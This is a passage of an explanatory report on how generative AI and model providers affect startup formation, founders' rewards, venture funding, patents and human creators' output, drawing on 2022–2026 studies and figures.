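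Depending on open-weight models has its own risks. Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, so government restrictions on them could remove much of the choice. Developers can also stop releasing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026 after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models. A firm can keep running the version it has downloaded, but that version will fall behind newer models.

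### Why a provider might help firms leave

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a provider will share with an application firm that may later switch. In the paper's economic model, the provider sets a fee and a level of openness, which covers documentation, tools and rights as well as weights. Openness makes the provider's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the firm puts more work into its product and uses the AI model more. Later a competitor arrives, and what the first provider has shared also makes the competitor's AI model cheaper to adapt.

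Experience with a model, by contrast, encourages a firm to stay. The more the firm uses the model, the better its staff know the model's weaknesses and how to work around them. If the two providers charge the same price, the firm stays when the value of each unit of experience, multiplied by the firm's use of the model so far, is at least as large as the incumbent's openness.

The table below applies the formulas to one of the paper's numerical examples, in which openness can range from 0 to 1.5 and the incumbent can charge a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5.

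| Value of experience | Provider's best strategy | Initial fee | Initial openness | Does the firm stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | No |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes |

When experience is worth little, keeping the firm would cost the provider too much, so it charges a high fee, shares everything, and earns what it can before the firm leaves. When experience is worth more, the provider still charges a high fee but shares much less, to make leaving harder. When experience is worth even more, the provider does best to charge a low fee and share a lot, because the firm will then use the model so much that it won't want to leave.

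A provider can therefore use generous terms to lock a firm in. In this model, that does the firm little harm, because the competitor's low price forces the incumbent to keep its later fee low too. Without such a competitor, the provider could offer cheap access first and then gradually squeeze the firm, as in Besanson's model.

Forcing a provider to share everything can backfire. In the bottom row of the table, the provider could not keep the firm under full openness, so it would go back to the high fee. The firm would put 39% less work into its product at first and 9% more later, after moving to the competitor. Xu and colleagues show that the early loss to society can outweigh the later gain, but this problem can disappear if the firm can take its experience to the competitor. An application firm can make some of its experience portable by writing tests that work with any model.

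### What a provider earns from other firms' applications

Besanson attributes about 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses and paid access. OpenAI gets about 34% of its revenue from access and the rest from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic therefore seems to have more to lose by driving application firms away, which is why Besanson considers its consumer business low-risk.

Totals like these can be misleading, because a provider can disadvantage some customers and not others. Suppose it makes $50m a year from legal startups and $5bn from everyone else, and that its own legal application would earn an extra $80m if the startups had worse service. Even if all the startups left, it would gain $30m. But if customers in other industries feared the same treatment and cut their spending by 1%, the provider would lose another $50m and end up $20m worse off.

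That fear protects the legal startups only if other customers find out. They would notice a public cut-off at once, but slower answers or a slightly weaker model are much harder to detect.

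## Has generative AI made founding a firm more common and more rewarding?

Americans are applying to start businesses in unusually large numbers. They filed 501,609 applications in October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. Duprey (2026) reports in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* that the monthly average since January 2025 is about 70% higher than in 2018 and 2019.

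Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, can explain only part of that rise, because applications had already climbed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, counted 5.6 million applications in 2025, up 24% since ChatGPT's release, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). Combined with Duprey's figures, this count implies that nearly half the increase since 2018 and 2019 came before ChatGPT. But growth has been strongest in the sectors most exposed to AI.

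An application is also only a request for a tax number, so it doesn't show that a company has been founded. In October, 34,131 applicants (6.8%) said they planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of that month's applications to lead to a business with employees within four quarters.

Duprey considers AI the most likely reason for the boom in one-person businesses. With a monthly AI subscription, a founder can now get first drafts of a website, adverts and accounts, which used to take several people. But Duprey points out that consumer confidence was at a level usually seen in recessions, even though unemployment was only 4.1%. Some people applying to start a business may just want a second income in case they lose their job.

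### Industries that use AI more

To separate the effect of AI from other causes, *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares industries that use AI a lot with industries that use it little. It measures each industry's AI exposure, meaning how much of the industry's work people use AI for, using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude in December 2024. The records show how often people asked for help with each of about 19,000 work tasks. The paper combines the tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then averages the scores within each industry, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. If programmers scored 0.4 and every other occupation scored zero, an industry in which a quarter of the staff were programmers would score 0.1.

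Software companies score high, carmakers and healthcare fall in the middle, and mining and delivery services score low. Records of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot give similar results, so the findings don't depend on who uses Claude.

Bena and colleagues split industries at the median exposure to AI and compare how the number of new firms changed in each half after 2022. Suppose it rises by 50% in the more exposed half and by 25% in the other. The 25% represents the effect of things that affected all industries, such as interest rates. The estimated effect of AI is then 20%, because 150 divided by 125 is 1.2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the two halves would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In the Census Bureau's data, the two halves moved together until the autumn of 2022 and began to diverge soon afterwards. The gap between them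 remained when Bena and colleagues left out 2020 and adjusted for how badly the pandemic had hit each industry.

They found a gap of just over 20% in commercial records of new firms from 2020 to 2024. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which depends heavily on the data. In the Census Bureau's monthly applications, which they could divide into only about 20 broad sectors, the gap was 3.8%, or 5.5% for corporations. Broad sectors mix exposed work with unexposed work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the larger figure comes from much narrower industries, and a few extra firms can produce a big percentage in a tiny industry.

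The extra firms were small. In exposed industries, more firms started below their industry's usual size, while the number starting above it did not change. In a separate sample of startups, which averaged 4.6 employees, those in exposed categories began with about 25% fewer people. Exposed industries still gained enough new firms that jobs in firms less than two years old grew by 7.4% more there. Monthly pay in those firms also grew by about 5% more.

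Bena and colleagues also found that founders in exposed industries became more likely to have left a company that was hiring fast, but no more likely to have left one that was shrinking. These founders didn't take larger pay cuts either. They seem to have been taking an opportunity, whereas Duprey describes anxious workers looking for a backup. Both accounts may be right, because the data cover different kinds of founders. Bena and colleagues took theirs from Crunchbase, a database that venture investors use to find startups, while very few of the applicants in the Census Bureau's data plan to hire anyone.

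Many of the new startups build applications on other companies' AI models. Among those founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8% sold a product that depends on generative AI. Of all the startups with such products, only 1.3% built core models, infrastructure or data layers. About 44% relied heavily on other companies' models, and another 51% relied on them meaningfully but added substantial work of their own. Part of the increase in founding due to AI therefore comes from firms that a model provider could damage by raising prices, cutting off access or launching a rival product.

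### More launches, but no clear rise in payroll

Other researchers have found increases of very different sizes. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, define a market as one industry in one American state. They find that about 6% more startups formed each quarter in the more exposed markets after ChatGPT's release. The total number of active startups there rose by only about 1%, since each quarter's new firms are a small addition to those that already exist. (A summary by the university where three of the four work, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, gives an increase of about 7% in active startups, which is much more than the paper's estimate.)

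Cai and colleagues, whose Chinese data showed a surge in small firms and a fall in large ones, also compared places instead of industries. They divided the country into map cells of about 5 square kilometres and identified those where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, each of these cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. That is roughly 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Patents unrelated to AI did not predict a similar surge, which suggests that AI skills mattered rather than a general talent for invention.

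The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell in the cells with AI patents, so much of the growth came from beginners. Retail, business services and online platforms gained the most. Construction and manufacturing had slightly fewer new firms, as one would expect if AI does little to cut the cost of building a factory.

The largest effects come from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software products. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) finds that launches rose by 42% more in categories that use AI heavily. The effect was twice as large for founders without a managerial background. The median time to launch also fell more in these categories, so founders there go without a normal salary for less time.

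Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied 160,143 launches on the same website. Annual launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and were nearly twice their earlier level by 2025. Solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. People working alone made their largest gains in categories that teams had dominated, such as financial technology.

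Most of these launches led to little further activity on Product Hunt. Among products made by one person, 97% had no update there within a year, compared with 95.1% before ChatGPT. A launch was therefore a weak sign of a lasting business even before AI. The rise since then is small, and makers can improve a product without announcing it on the site, so it isn't evidence that AI has made founders less committed.

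Teams increased their share of each day's ten highest-ranked products from 50% to 53%, although their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI helps people enter without helping them reach the top alone. But a daily top ten has ten places no matter how many good products appear, so it can't show whether the number of good products has grown. People working alone now fill slightly fewer of those places while launching roughly twice as many products as before, so the chance that any one of their products reaches the top ten has fallen by about half.

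By contrast, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find no effect of AI on the number of jobs at newly opened workplaces. They used official American data up to March 2026 to compare industries within the same sector. Industries more exposed to AI had gained no more jobs from workplace openings since late 2022 than less exposed ones.

This does not necessarily contradict the 7.4% rise in jobs at young firms, because the two results measure different things. A new branch of an old supermarket chain counts as an opening, while Bena and colleagues counted only jobs at young firms. A boom across the technology sector would also raise Bena and colleagues' estimate, since they compared all industries with one another, but it would have little effect on Esposito and Zhang's comparison of one technology industry with another.

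Esposito and Zhang give two possible explanations for their result. AI may be creating firms that have yet to hire, since founders can work unpaid on a product for a long time, in which case applications would rise years before payroll. Or AI may have no effect on payroll. The data fit both explanations equally well, so they don't show whether the boom is real, but they do rule out a large and rapid wave of hiring by new firms in exposed industries.

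| Study | What it counts | What it compares | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Bhatia | Product Hunt launches | Product categories | 42% more |
| Bena and colleagues | New American firms | Narrow industries | Just over 20% more |
| Bena and colleagues | American business applications | Broad sectors | 3.8% more |
| Gupta and colleagues | New American startups | Industries within states | About 6% more |
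| Cai and colleagues | Chinese company registrations | Parts of the same city | 6% of all new firms |
| Esposito and Zhang | Jobs at new American workplaces | Industries within sectors | No clear difference |

More people are clearly trying to found firms. The evidence for an increase in larger new firms is much weaker, since new firms above the usual size have not increased in the United States and have become rarer in China.

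### Smaller first cheques

The best measure of a founder's reward would be the money the founder is left with when the firm is sold, listed or closed. Most startups founded since 2022 have not reached that point, so researchers have had to look at funding instead.

Gupta and colleagues studied 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. They compared venture capital firms that had put most of their money into markets exposed to AI with firms that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed firms cut their average first investment by about 12% and made 7% to 8% more first investments, relative to the other firms. At those rates, a firm that used to put $2m into each of 100 startups would put $1.76m into each of 108, for a total of about $190m instead of $200m. The actual change in total investment was too small to distinguish from zero.

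A smaller funding round can be good or bad for a founder. Suppose investors used to pay $2m for 20% of a startup. If they now pay $1.76m for 17.6%, they still value the company at $10m, and the founder keeps more of it because the product costs less to build. If they pay $1.76m for the same 20%, they value the company at only $8.8m. Gupta and colleagues favour the explanation that AI has made experiments cheaper. That is plausible, but telling the two possibilities apart requires knowing what share investors received as well as how much they paid.

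Startups that already existed when ChatGPT came out seem to have done well. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They estimate that a startup whose work was entirely exposed to AI would have become 21% more likely to receive venture funding and would have raised about 50% more in total, while cutting its staff by 8%. Few startups are close to that exposed. The average exposure was 31%, and a startup ten points above the average would get only about a tenth of the benefit, or a roughly 2% better chance of funding. These firms also had products and customers before the rush of new entrants, so their success is weak evidence of what newcomers can expect.

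Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, found that using AI can reduce how much money a startup raises. They matched high-tech software startups that used generative AI in open product development, where outsiders can follow the work, with similar startups that did not. The AI users raised about 15% less, and the gap was largest in competitive markets where many similar firms had also adopted AI. But startups aiming at a broad market raised roughly 30% more if they adopted AI within six months of its release, before one design had become standard.

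This pattern fits the idea that a saving available to every rival gives nobody a lasting advantage. The rivals here are other startups, so the 15% does not measure the effect of competing with OpenAI or Anthropic. It is not necessarily a loss either, because a startup that uses AI well may need less money. Matching can also miss differences between the two groups. For example, weak startups may turn to AI because they are already struggling to raise funds.

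Cao and Bhatia found that AI made almost no difference on average to a new venture's chance of getting venture capital, though it improved the chance for founders with technical experience. Together with the surge in launches, this suggests that AI has made it much easier to make a product but not much easier to convince an investor that it will grow.

Funding is an incomplete measure of reward, especially now. Bena and colleagues found that entry rose more outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the main centres of American venture capital, and that founders in exposed industries had become less likely to describe themselves as skilled at raising money. A founder who never takes on an investor keeps the whole company, but that company would count as unfunded in every study above, even if it made its owner rich.

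### Two companies and a third of the money

Global venture funding reached a record $510bn in the first half of 2026, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Kommersant's *Мировой венчурный рынок вырос до $698,3 млрд за три квартала 2026 года* (2026) puts the nine-month total at $698.3bn, twice the previous year's figure. OpenAI and Anthropic received about a third of it. In the first quarter alone, four AI deals in the United States exceeded $10bn each, according to KPMG (2026).

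AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8bn in venture funding in the United States, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, we can combine these sources to estimate roughly how the American money was divided.

| Who received it, January to September 2026 | Approximate amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
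| OpenAI and Anthropic | $230bn | 45% |
| Other AI companies | $195bn | 38% |
| Everyone else | $90bn | 17% |

Other companies raised more than they had a year earlier, even though a third of worldwide funding went to OpenAI and Anthropic. If worldwide funding doubled to $698.3bn, it was about $350bn a year earlier. Companies other than those two raised about $465bn of the new total, a third more than all companies combined had raised in the earlier period.

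But the number of deals fell by 23%, so the extra money went to fewer companies. The number of deals matters more to a typical founder than the total invested. The fall also differs from what Gupta and colleagues saw up to 2024, when investors in exposed markets were making more but smaller investments. Investors may have changed their approach after 2024, or deals may have fallen everywhere but less in exposed markets, which would be consistent with both findings. Databases often record small deals late, so the fall may shrink as more are added.

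Concentration seems milder outside the United States. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives AI's share of worldwide funding in the third quarter and describes a new group of companies receiving money alongside a few large ones. The category "AI companies" can include chip designers and robot makers as well as application firms, so the $195bn in the table is an upper limit on what American application firms received.

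Revenue is harder than funding to divide between model providers and the companies that build on their models. Businesses spent about $177bn on AI in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $437.4B Commitments, Enterprise AI Spend Hits $177B, Sequoia Closes London Office* (Dominguez, 2026), but this total does not show how much model providers kept. Sales figures can also count the same dollar twice. If customers pay $100 for a coding tool and its maker passes $70 to a model provider, the two companies report $170 of revenue between them. The maker reports more revenue than the provider but has only $30 left to pay its staff and founders.

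The share of revenue that application firms keep after paying for models would be the most useful figure for judging a founder's reward, but few private companies publish it. Rojas found that two companies take 70% of business spending in coding, which may leave little for a newcomer. Coding is unusual because model providers entered it early and with great effort, so other markets may leave more room.

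### What investors and founders expect

Some in the industry expect AI to make founders richer than ever. Gupta and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that his friends who run technology companies have a betting pool on the year when one person will first build a billion-dollar company alone. Altman sells the tools such a person would use, so he has a commercial interest in encouraging the idea.

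Paul Monasterio, a co-founder of Kalepa, which sells AI to insurers, expects model providers to wipe out many startups. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over*, argues that Anthropic will have to sell into almost every category of software, including markets that its own customers depend on, to pay for its spending commitments. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5tn and has committed to about $900.9bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

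Monasterio doesn't object to this. In his view, many startups sell a product that a strong model could rebuild from a single request, now or within six months, and they spend more on each customer than the customer brings in. Some hope that cheaper models will rescue them, but he points out that cheaper models also make it easier for a provider to offer the same product. If the provider's version is better and costs less, customers gain by switching. He expects firms to survive if they have something a provider can't copy, such as data about how an industry works, physical assets, network effects or customers' trust.

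Kalepa would pass that test by its founder's description, so Monasterio has an interest in choosing it. He also assumes that specialised firms will continue to have access to good models. Martin Casado, the investor on Cursor's board, expects providers to keep their most powerful models to themselves. If that happened, an insurance startup with excellent data might still lose to a provider with a much better model.

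Monasterio thinks only startups with nothing of their own are in danger, and that founders can respond by choosing better ideas. On Casado's view, even a good idea would not be enough, and the incentive to found any application firm would weaken.

Stock-market investors reacted strongly when Anthropic released its plugins for legal and other office work at the start of 2026. Software, financial services and asset management companies lost roughly $285bn in market value within days, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Monasterio cites. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by as much as 18%, and shares in LegalZoom by nearly 20%.

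The reaction shows that investors take competition from model providers seriously, but it is weaker evidence about founders, because the companies that lost value were established ones. If investors expected AI to make legal software cheap to produce, those companies would lose value whether the new products came from Anthropic or from a hundred startups, and the startups would be better off. Share prices could also have fallen for other reasons that week.

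Private investors have continued to put very large sums into AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. They probably would not if they expected those two to take the whole market. But investors made fewer deals than a year earlier, so they may be backing a small group of firms that they think can withstand competition from the providers and turning away the rest. Funding totals do not count the founders whom investors turned down for being too close to a provider's next product.

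### The study that would isolate the providers' effect

Founders save the most money in the industries that use AI most, but model providers also have the most reason to enter those industries. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with those that don't therefore mixes the effect of the savings with the effect of potential competition from model providers.

In the invented figures below, each kind of market had 100 new firms in the year before a provider launched a product.

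| Kind of market | New firms the year after |
|---|---|
| AI is useful, and a provider launches its own product | 90 |
| AI is just as useful, but no provider has launched one | 120 |
| AI is of little use | 105 |

Useful AI raises the number of new firms by 14%, from 105 to 120, and the provider's launch then reduces it by 25%, to 90. A researcher who pools the first two kinds would wrongly conclude that AI has no effect, because their average is 105, the same as where AI is of little use. Similarly, the 20% that Bena and colleagues found could be the whole benefit of cheap tools, or what remains of a larger benefit after fear of the providers has driven some founders away.

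The problem is worse because Cai and colleagues' registrations, Gupta and colleagues' funding rounds and the firm records behind Bena and colleagues' 20% all end in 2024. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and its office plugins a year later. ChatGPT competed with some writing tools from its first day, but for most of the period studied, application firms had little direct competition from their suppliers, so the studies mostly measure the arrival of cheap tools. The Census Bureau's data on business applications run to October 2026, but without a comparison group, the effect of a provider's entry can't be separated from everything else that happened that year.

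A better study would start from a dated list of products that model providers have launched, such as Claude Code, the legal plugins and Claude Design. For each launch, researchers would use product descriptions to find the most similar startups. They would then compare those startups' markets with markets where AI was equally useful and already as widely used, but where no provider had launched a product. The differences in the number of new firms, first funding rounds and the share of new firms that investors funded would give a much better estimate of the effect of a provider's entry.

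Providers choose which markets to enter, just as large companies choose which startups to buy, so the comparison could mislead in the same way as the acquisition studies. Studying unexpected launches would help, because founders and investors could not have reacted beforehand. It would also help to study products that a provider announced and then delayed for reasons unrelated to the market, such as a shortage of computing power.

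The study would also have to follow the people who gave up, since they may still contribute to the economy in another market. App developers threatened by Google moved their efforts to other products, and a founder might likewise leave legal software for insurance software. Career records like those Gupta and colleagues used could show whether programmers and lawyers who might have founded a firm did so in another market or stayed in their jobs.

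Even this comparison would not separate the effects of a provider's market power from the effects of what AI can do. Releases of strong open-weight models offer a way to separate them, because such a release makes AI better at a task for everyone without putting the product in front of a provider's existing customers or giving anyone the power to cut off a rival. If new legal startups became rare after an open-weight release as well as after a provider's launch, the main cause would be what AI can do, and rules for providers would not reverse the decline.

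An experiment with investors could give a quicker answer. Researchers could show venture capitalists descriptions of invented startups and randomly add a note that a model provider had announced a similar product. The random assignment would let them attribute any difference in the investors' interest to that threat. To test the other cause, they could change the note to say that a free open-weight model could now do the same work. Investors might answer differently with real money at stake, but the experiment would take months. A study of real launches would probably take years, since Koski and colleagues found that the decline in funding after large technology companies' acquisitions became clear only from the fifth or sixth year.

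## If AI can invent and run companies, what incentive is left for people?

Even if model providers competed fiercely and never copied a customer's product, AI's abilities could leave founders with less to gain. A model might do what a startup's product does and also run the company, so investors would no longer need a human founder.

The writer Rudolf Laine made the argument about investors in an essay at the end of 2024. He was writing about labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people.

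### Why investors need founders

Laine first asks why outsiders ever beat rich companies. He answers that exceptional people are hard to hire with money. Great engineers are rare, and an investor who isn't a good engineer can't easily recognise one. Many of them also care so much about a project that a high salary won't tempt them away. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley into the air. Laine also cites SpaceX's success against Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, although one critic replied that SpaceX was never the poorer of the two.

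Labour-replacing AI would remove these obstacles. Once an AI system has proved to be an outstanding engineer or manager, anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of it. Investors would no longer have to spot talent early or outbid one another for it, and the system would have no project of its own to pursue instead. A venture capital firm could then launch hundreds of AI-run startups without looking for human founders.

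Suppose a venture would be worth $10m with a human founder, and an investor could instead pay $0.5m for an AI to run it. The founder can't ask for more than the investor would gain by choosing them over the AI.

| Value of the venture if an AI runs it | What the investor keeps after paying for the AI | Most the human founder can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| $3m | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| $9m | $8.5m | $1.5m |
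| $10m | $9.5m | $0.5m |

The founder is equally good in every row, but loses bargaining power as the alternative improves.

Founders could use the same AI and do without the investor. They would then compete on how many attempts they can afford. If an attempt costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of success, someone with $200,000 gets one try and will probably lose everything. A fund with $100m can make 500 attempts and expect 25 successes. Today a gifted founder can make up for having only one try with a much better chance than 5%. Laine fears that this advantage will disappear, and with it most of the ways people without money rise to the top. He thinks politics may be the least affected, because most people probably want human politicians.

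Laine concedes that current AI helps entrepreneurs. It lets small teams do more without hiring and makes unfamiliar fields easier to enter, which fits the rise in small new firms since 2022. He also accepts that founders could keep succeeding if AI remains mostly a tool and people supply the direction, but he considers this a narrow possibility.

### Upstarts, bottlenecks and human makers

Critics reply that rich companies often lose even when they have the talent. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips, data centres and enormous profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it among business customers. Google wasn't short of clever people, so cheap AI talent might not have helped.

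This is a good reason to expect new firms to keep beating old ones, but it doesn't follow that people will found the new firms. Google may have held back to protect its existing business, as Arrow's argument predicts, but a new company run by AI has no old product to protect either.

Another reply is that value moves to whatever remains scarce. If talent becomes cheap, the bottleneck might be computing power, energy, land, a regulator's permission, private data or customers' trust. This shift helps human founders only if they can earn the scarce resource through effort. A founder without much money can spend years winning the trust of hospital managers, but land and computing power go to whoever can pay for them.

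Customers may also prefer things made by people. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects listeners to keep caring that Taylor Swift is a woman singing about being in love, which no AI can copy. He predicts fewer intellectuals and artists, but thinks those who remain will matter more and put more of their own lives into their work.

This preference gives less protection in ordinary commercial markets. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large website that sells stock images to businesses and journalists. In December 2022, the site began to accept AI-generated images in some categories but kept them out of others, such as images containing brand names, because of legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam used the closed categories as a comparison. The site labels AI images, so buyers can identify them. Total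 sales nevertheless rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

Books seem to follow a similar pattern. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines self-published genre fiction and other genre titles on Amazon, and finds that books with substantial AI content took revenue and top sales ranks from other books through volume rather than quality. A fan may want a song by a particular person, but a law firm buying contract software has little reason to care who wrote it.

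### What AI already invents

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as villages that need a cable. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

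They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

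Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a decades-old algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on the same day. Competition between the two companies did not leave the problem for human mathematicians to solve.

A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. He worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month before, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together around 2050. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

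People still chose these problems, directed the models and, for the spanning tree, made the result understandable to others. Explaining results may keep mathematicians busy for a long time. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. But explaining a model's discovery is different work from discovering something oneself, and may attract different people.

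Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, but it can't confirm that a drug is safe or that customers will pay for a product. Laine predicted that human achievement in the hard sciences would probably end within a few years because AI improves fastest where success is clear-cut. The results of 2026 support his prediction more in mathematics than in fields that depend on slow experiments.

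There is much less evidence that AI can run a company. Skyfall AI, an American startup, bought three businesses and put its system Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one business but was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. Skyfall AI says that a human owner still sets the direction and makes critical decisions. Steve-001 is for digital businesses, such as small software products, and it took over firms that people had already started. Three firms without a comparison group can't show whether the AI did better than a human manager would have.

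However, people can already pay for some research without hiring a researcher. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed to a website where people can contribute money and AI agents to a joint attempt to settle P versus NP, even if they can't judge a mathematician's ability.

### Patents still need a human inventor

Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly, but the law reserves them for inventions by people. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. A US federal appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did the same in 2023.

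People can still patent inventions they make with AI's help. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. An invention is patentable only if a person conceived it, meaning that they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. An engineer who thinks of a new valve and uses a model to test its dimensions would meet this requirement, but someone who asks a model for a better valve and receives a finished design may not.

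The spanning-tree paper credits a model with the main ideas behind its algorithm, so its authors would find it hard to call themselves the inventors by this standard. American law doesn't usually allow patents on pure mathematics, but most patent applicants have a strong reason to be less candid about a model's role. Patent examiners rarely investigate who had the idea, so the question is more likely to come up later, when a competitor asks a court to cancel the patent.

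Under the rule, a company with an AI system still needs a person to have the idea if it wants a patent. But employees normally sign their patents over to their employer, so most of the benefit goes to the company. Human inventors may also have to compete with AI designs that are free to use because nobody can patent them. If a free design saves a factory $80 and an inventor's patented design saves $100, the inventor can charge at most $20.

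AI could weaken even a valid patent. A model that proposes hundreds of alternative designs makes it even cheaper for rivals to invent around the patent. Patents also require an invention to be new and not obvious to an ordinary expert. If AI systems publish millions of designs, a person's invention may no longer be new, and many more inventions may be obvious to an expert with a good model. The US patent office asked for public comments in 2024 on how AI affects both requirements.

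### Who gives up when AI arrives

Several studies have measured whether people cut back on their work when AI enters their field. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) used data from Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga-style art. NovelAI, an image generator that was especially good at this style, launched in October 2022. It could make single illustrations but worked poorly for comics, because the characters have to look the same in every panel. The following month, AI made about 22% of the illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of the comics.

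The study therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, excluding the few who had adopted AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The most productive 1% of creators cut back disproportionately. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, as Pokémon might be, also uploaded less than other illustrators.

Illustrators also changed what they drew. The 15% most exposed to AI used fewer of the tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series. They behaved much like the app developers who moved to other products when they feared Google would enter their market.

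On the stock-image website, about 23% of the sellers who didn't use AI left, or roughly 230 a month. But so many AI users joined that the number of active sellers rose by 88%. Sales grew more slowly than the number of sellers, so average sales per seller fell by about a quarter. Human sellers lost less ground in pictures of people, for which the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. In small niche markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

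A count of sellers on this site would have shown a boom without showing that many existing makers had left and that the newcomers worked differently.

Question-and-answer websites are harder to interpret. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, by 14% on average, with the reduction reaching 28% by May 2023. This mostly shows that people were asking their questions elsewhere, not that experts had become less willing to answer them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in similar requests on Reddit, so even the drop in questions varies by site.

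In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed experts on Stack Overflow, meaning users who mainly answered other people's questions. A year before ChatGPT's release, these users each posted about 3.8 answers a week. When ChatGPT was released, that number immediately fell by about 0.2, and it then declined further. The share of their answers that askers accepted as the solution rose by about 2 percentage points.

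These experts may have answered less because there were fewer questions, or fewer that they could answer quickly. People still had work to do, but it had become harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, and found that basic ones fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

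Young mathematicians are more pessimistic. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and recent PhDs from almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of the 268 who replied had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. They answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and many who think about leaving will stay, so it is premature to conclude from the results that the field is dying, as Romero (2026) does in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

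Their worry is rational, though. Suppose a problem takes a person five years, and AI has a one-in-five chance of solving it in any given year. The person will finish first only about a third of the time, compared with 80% for a one-year problem. Long, ambitious projects therefore lose the most appeal, much as copying most harms founders with costly ventures. DeepTech describes an Italian mathematician who had worked alone on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly twelve years and rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time the AI proof appeared.

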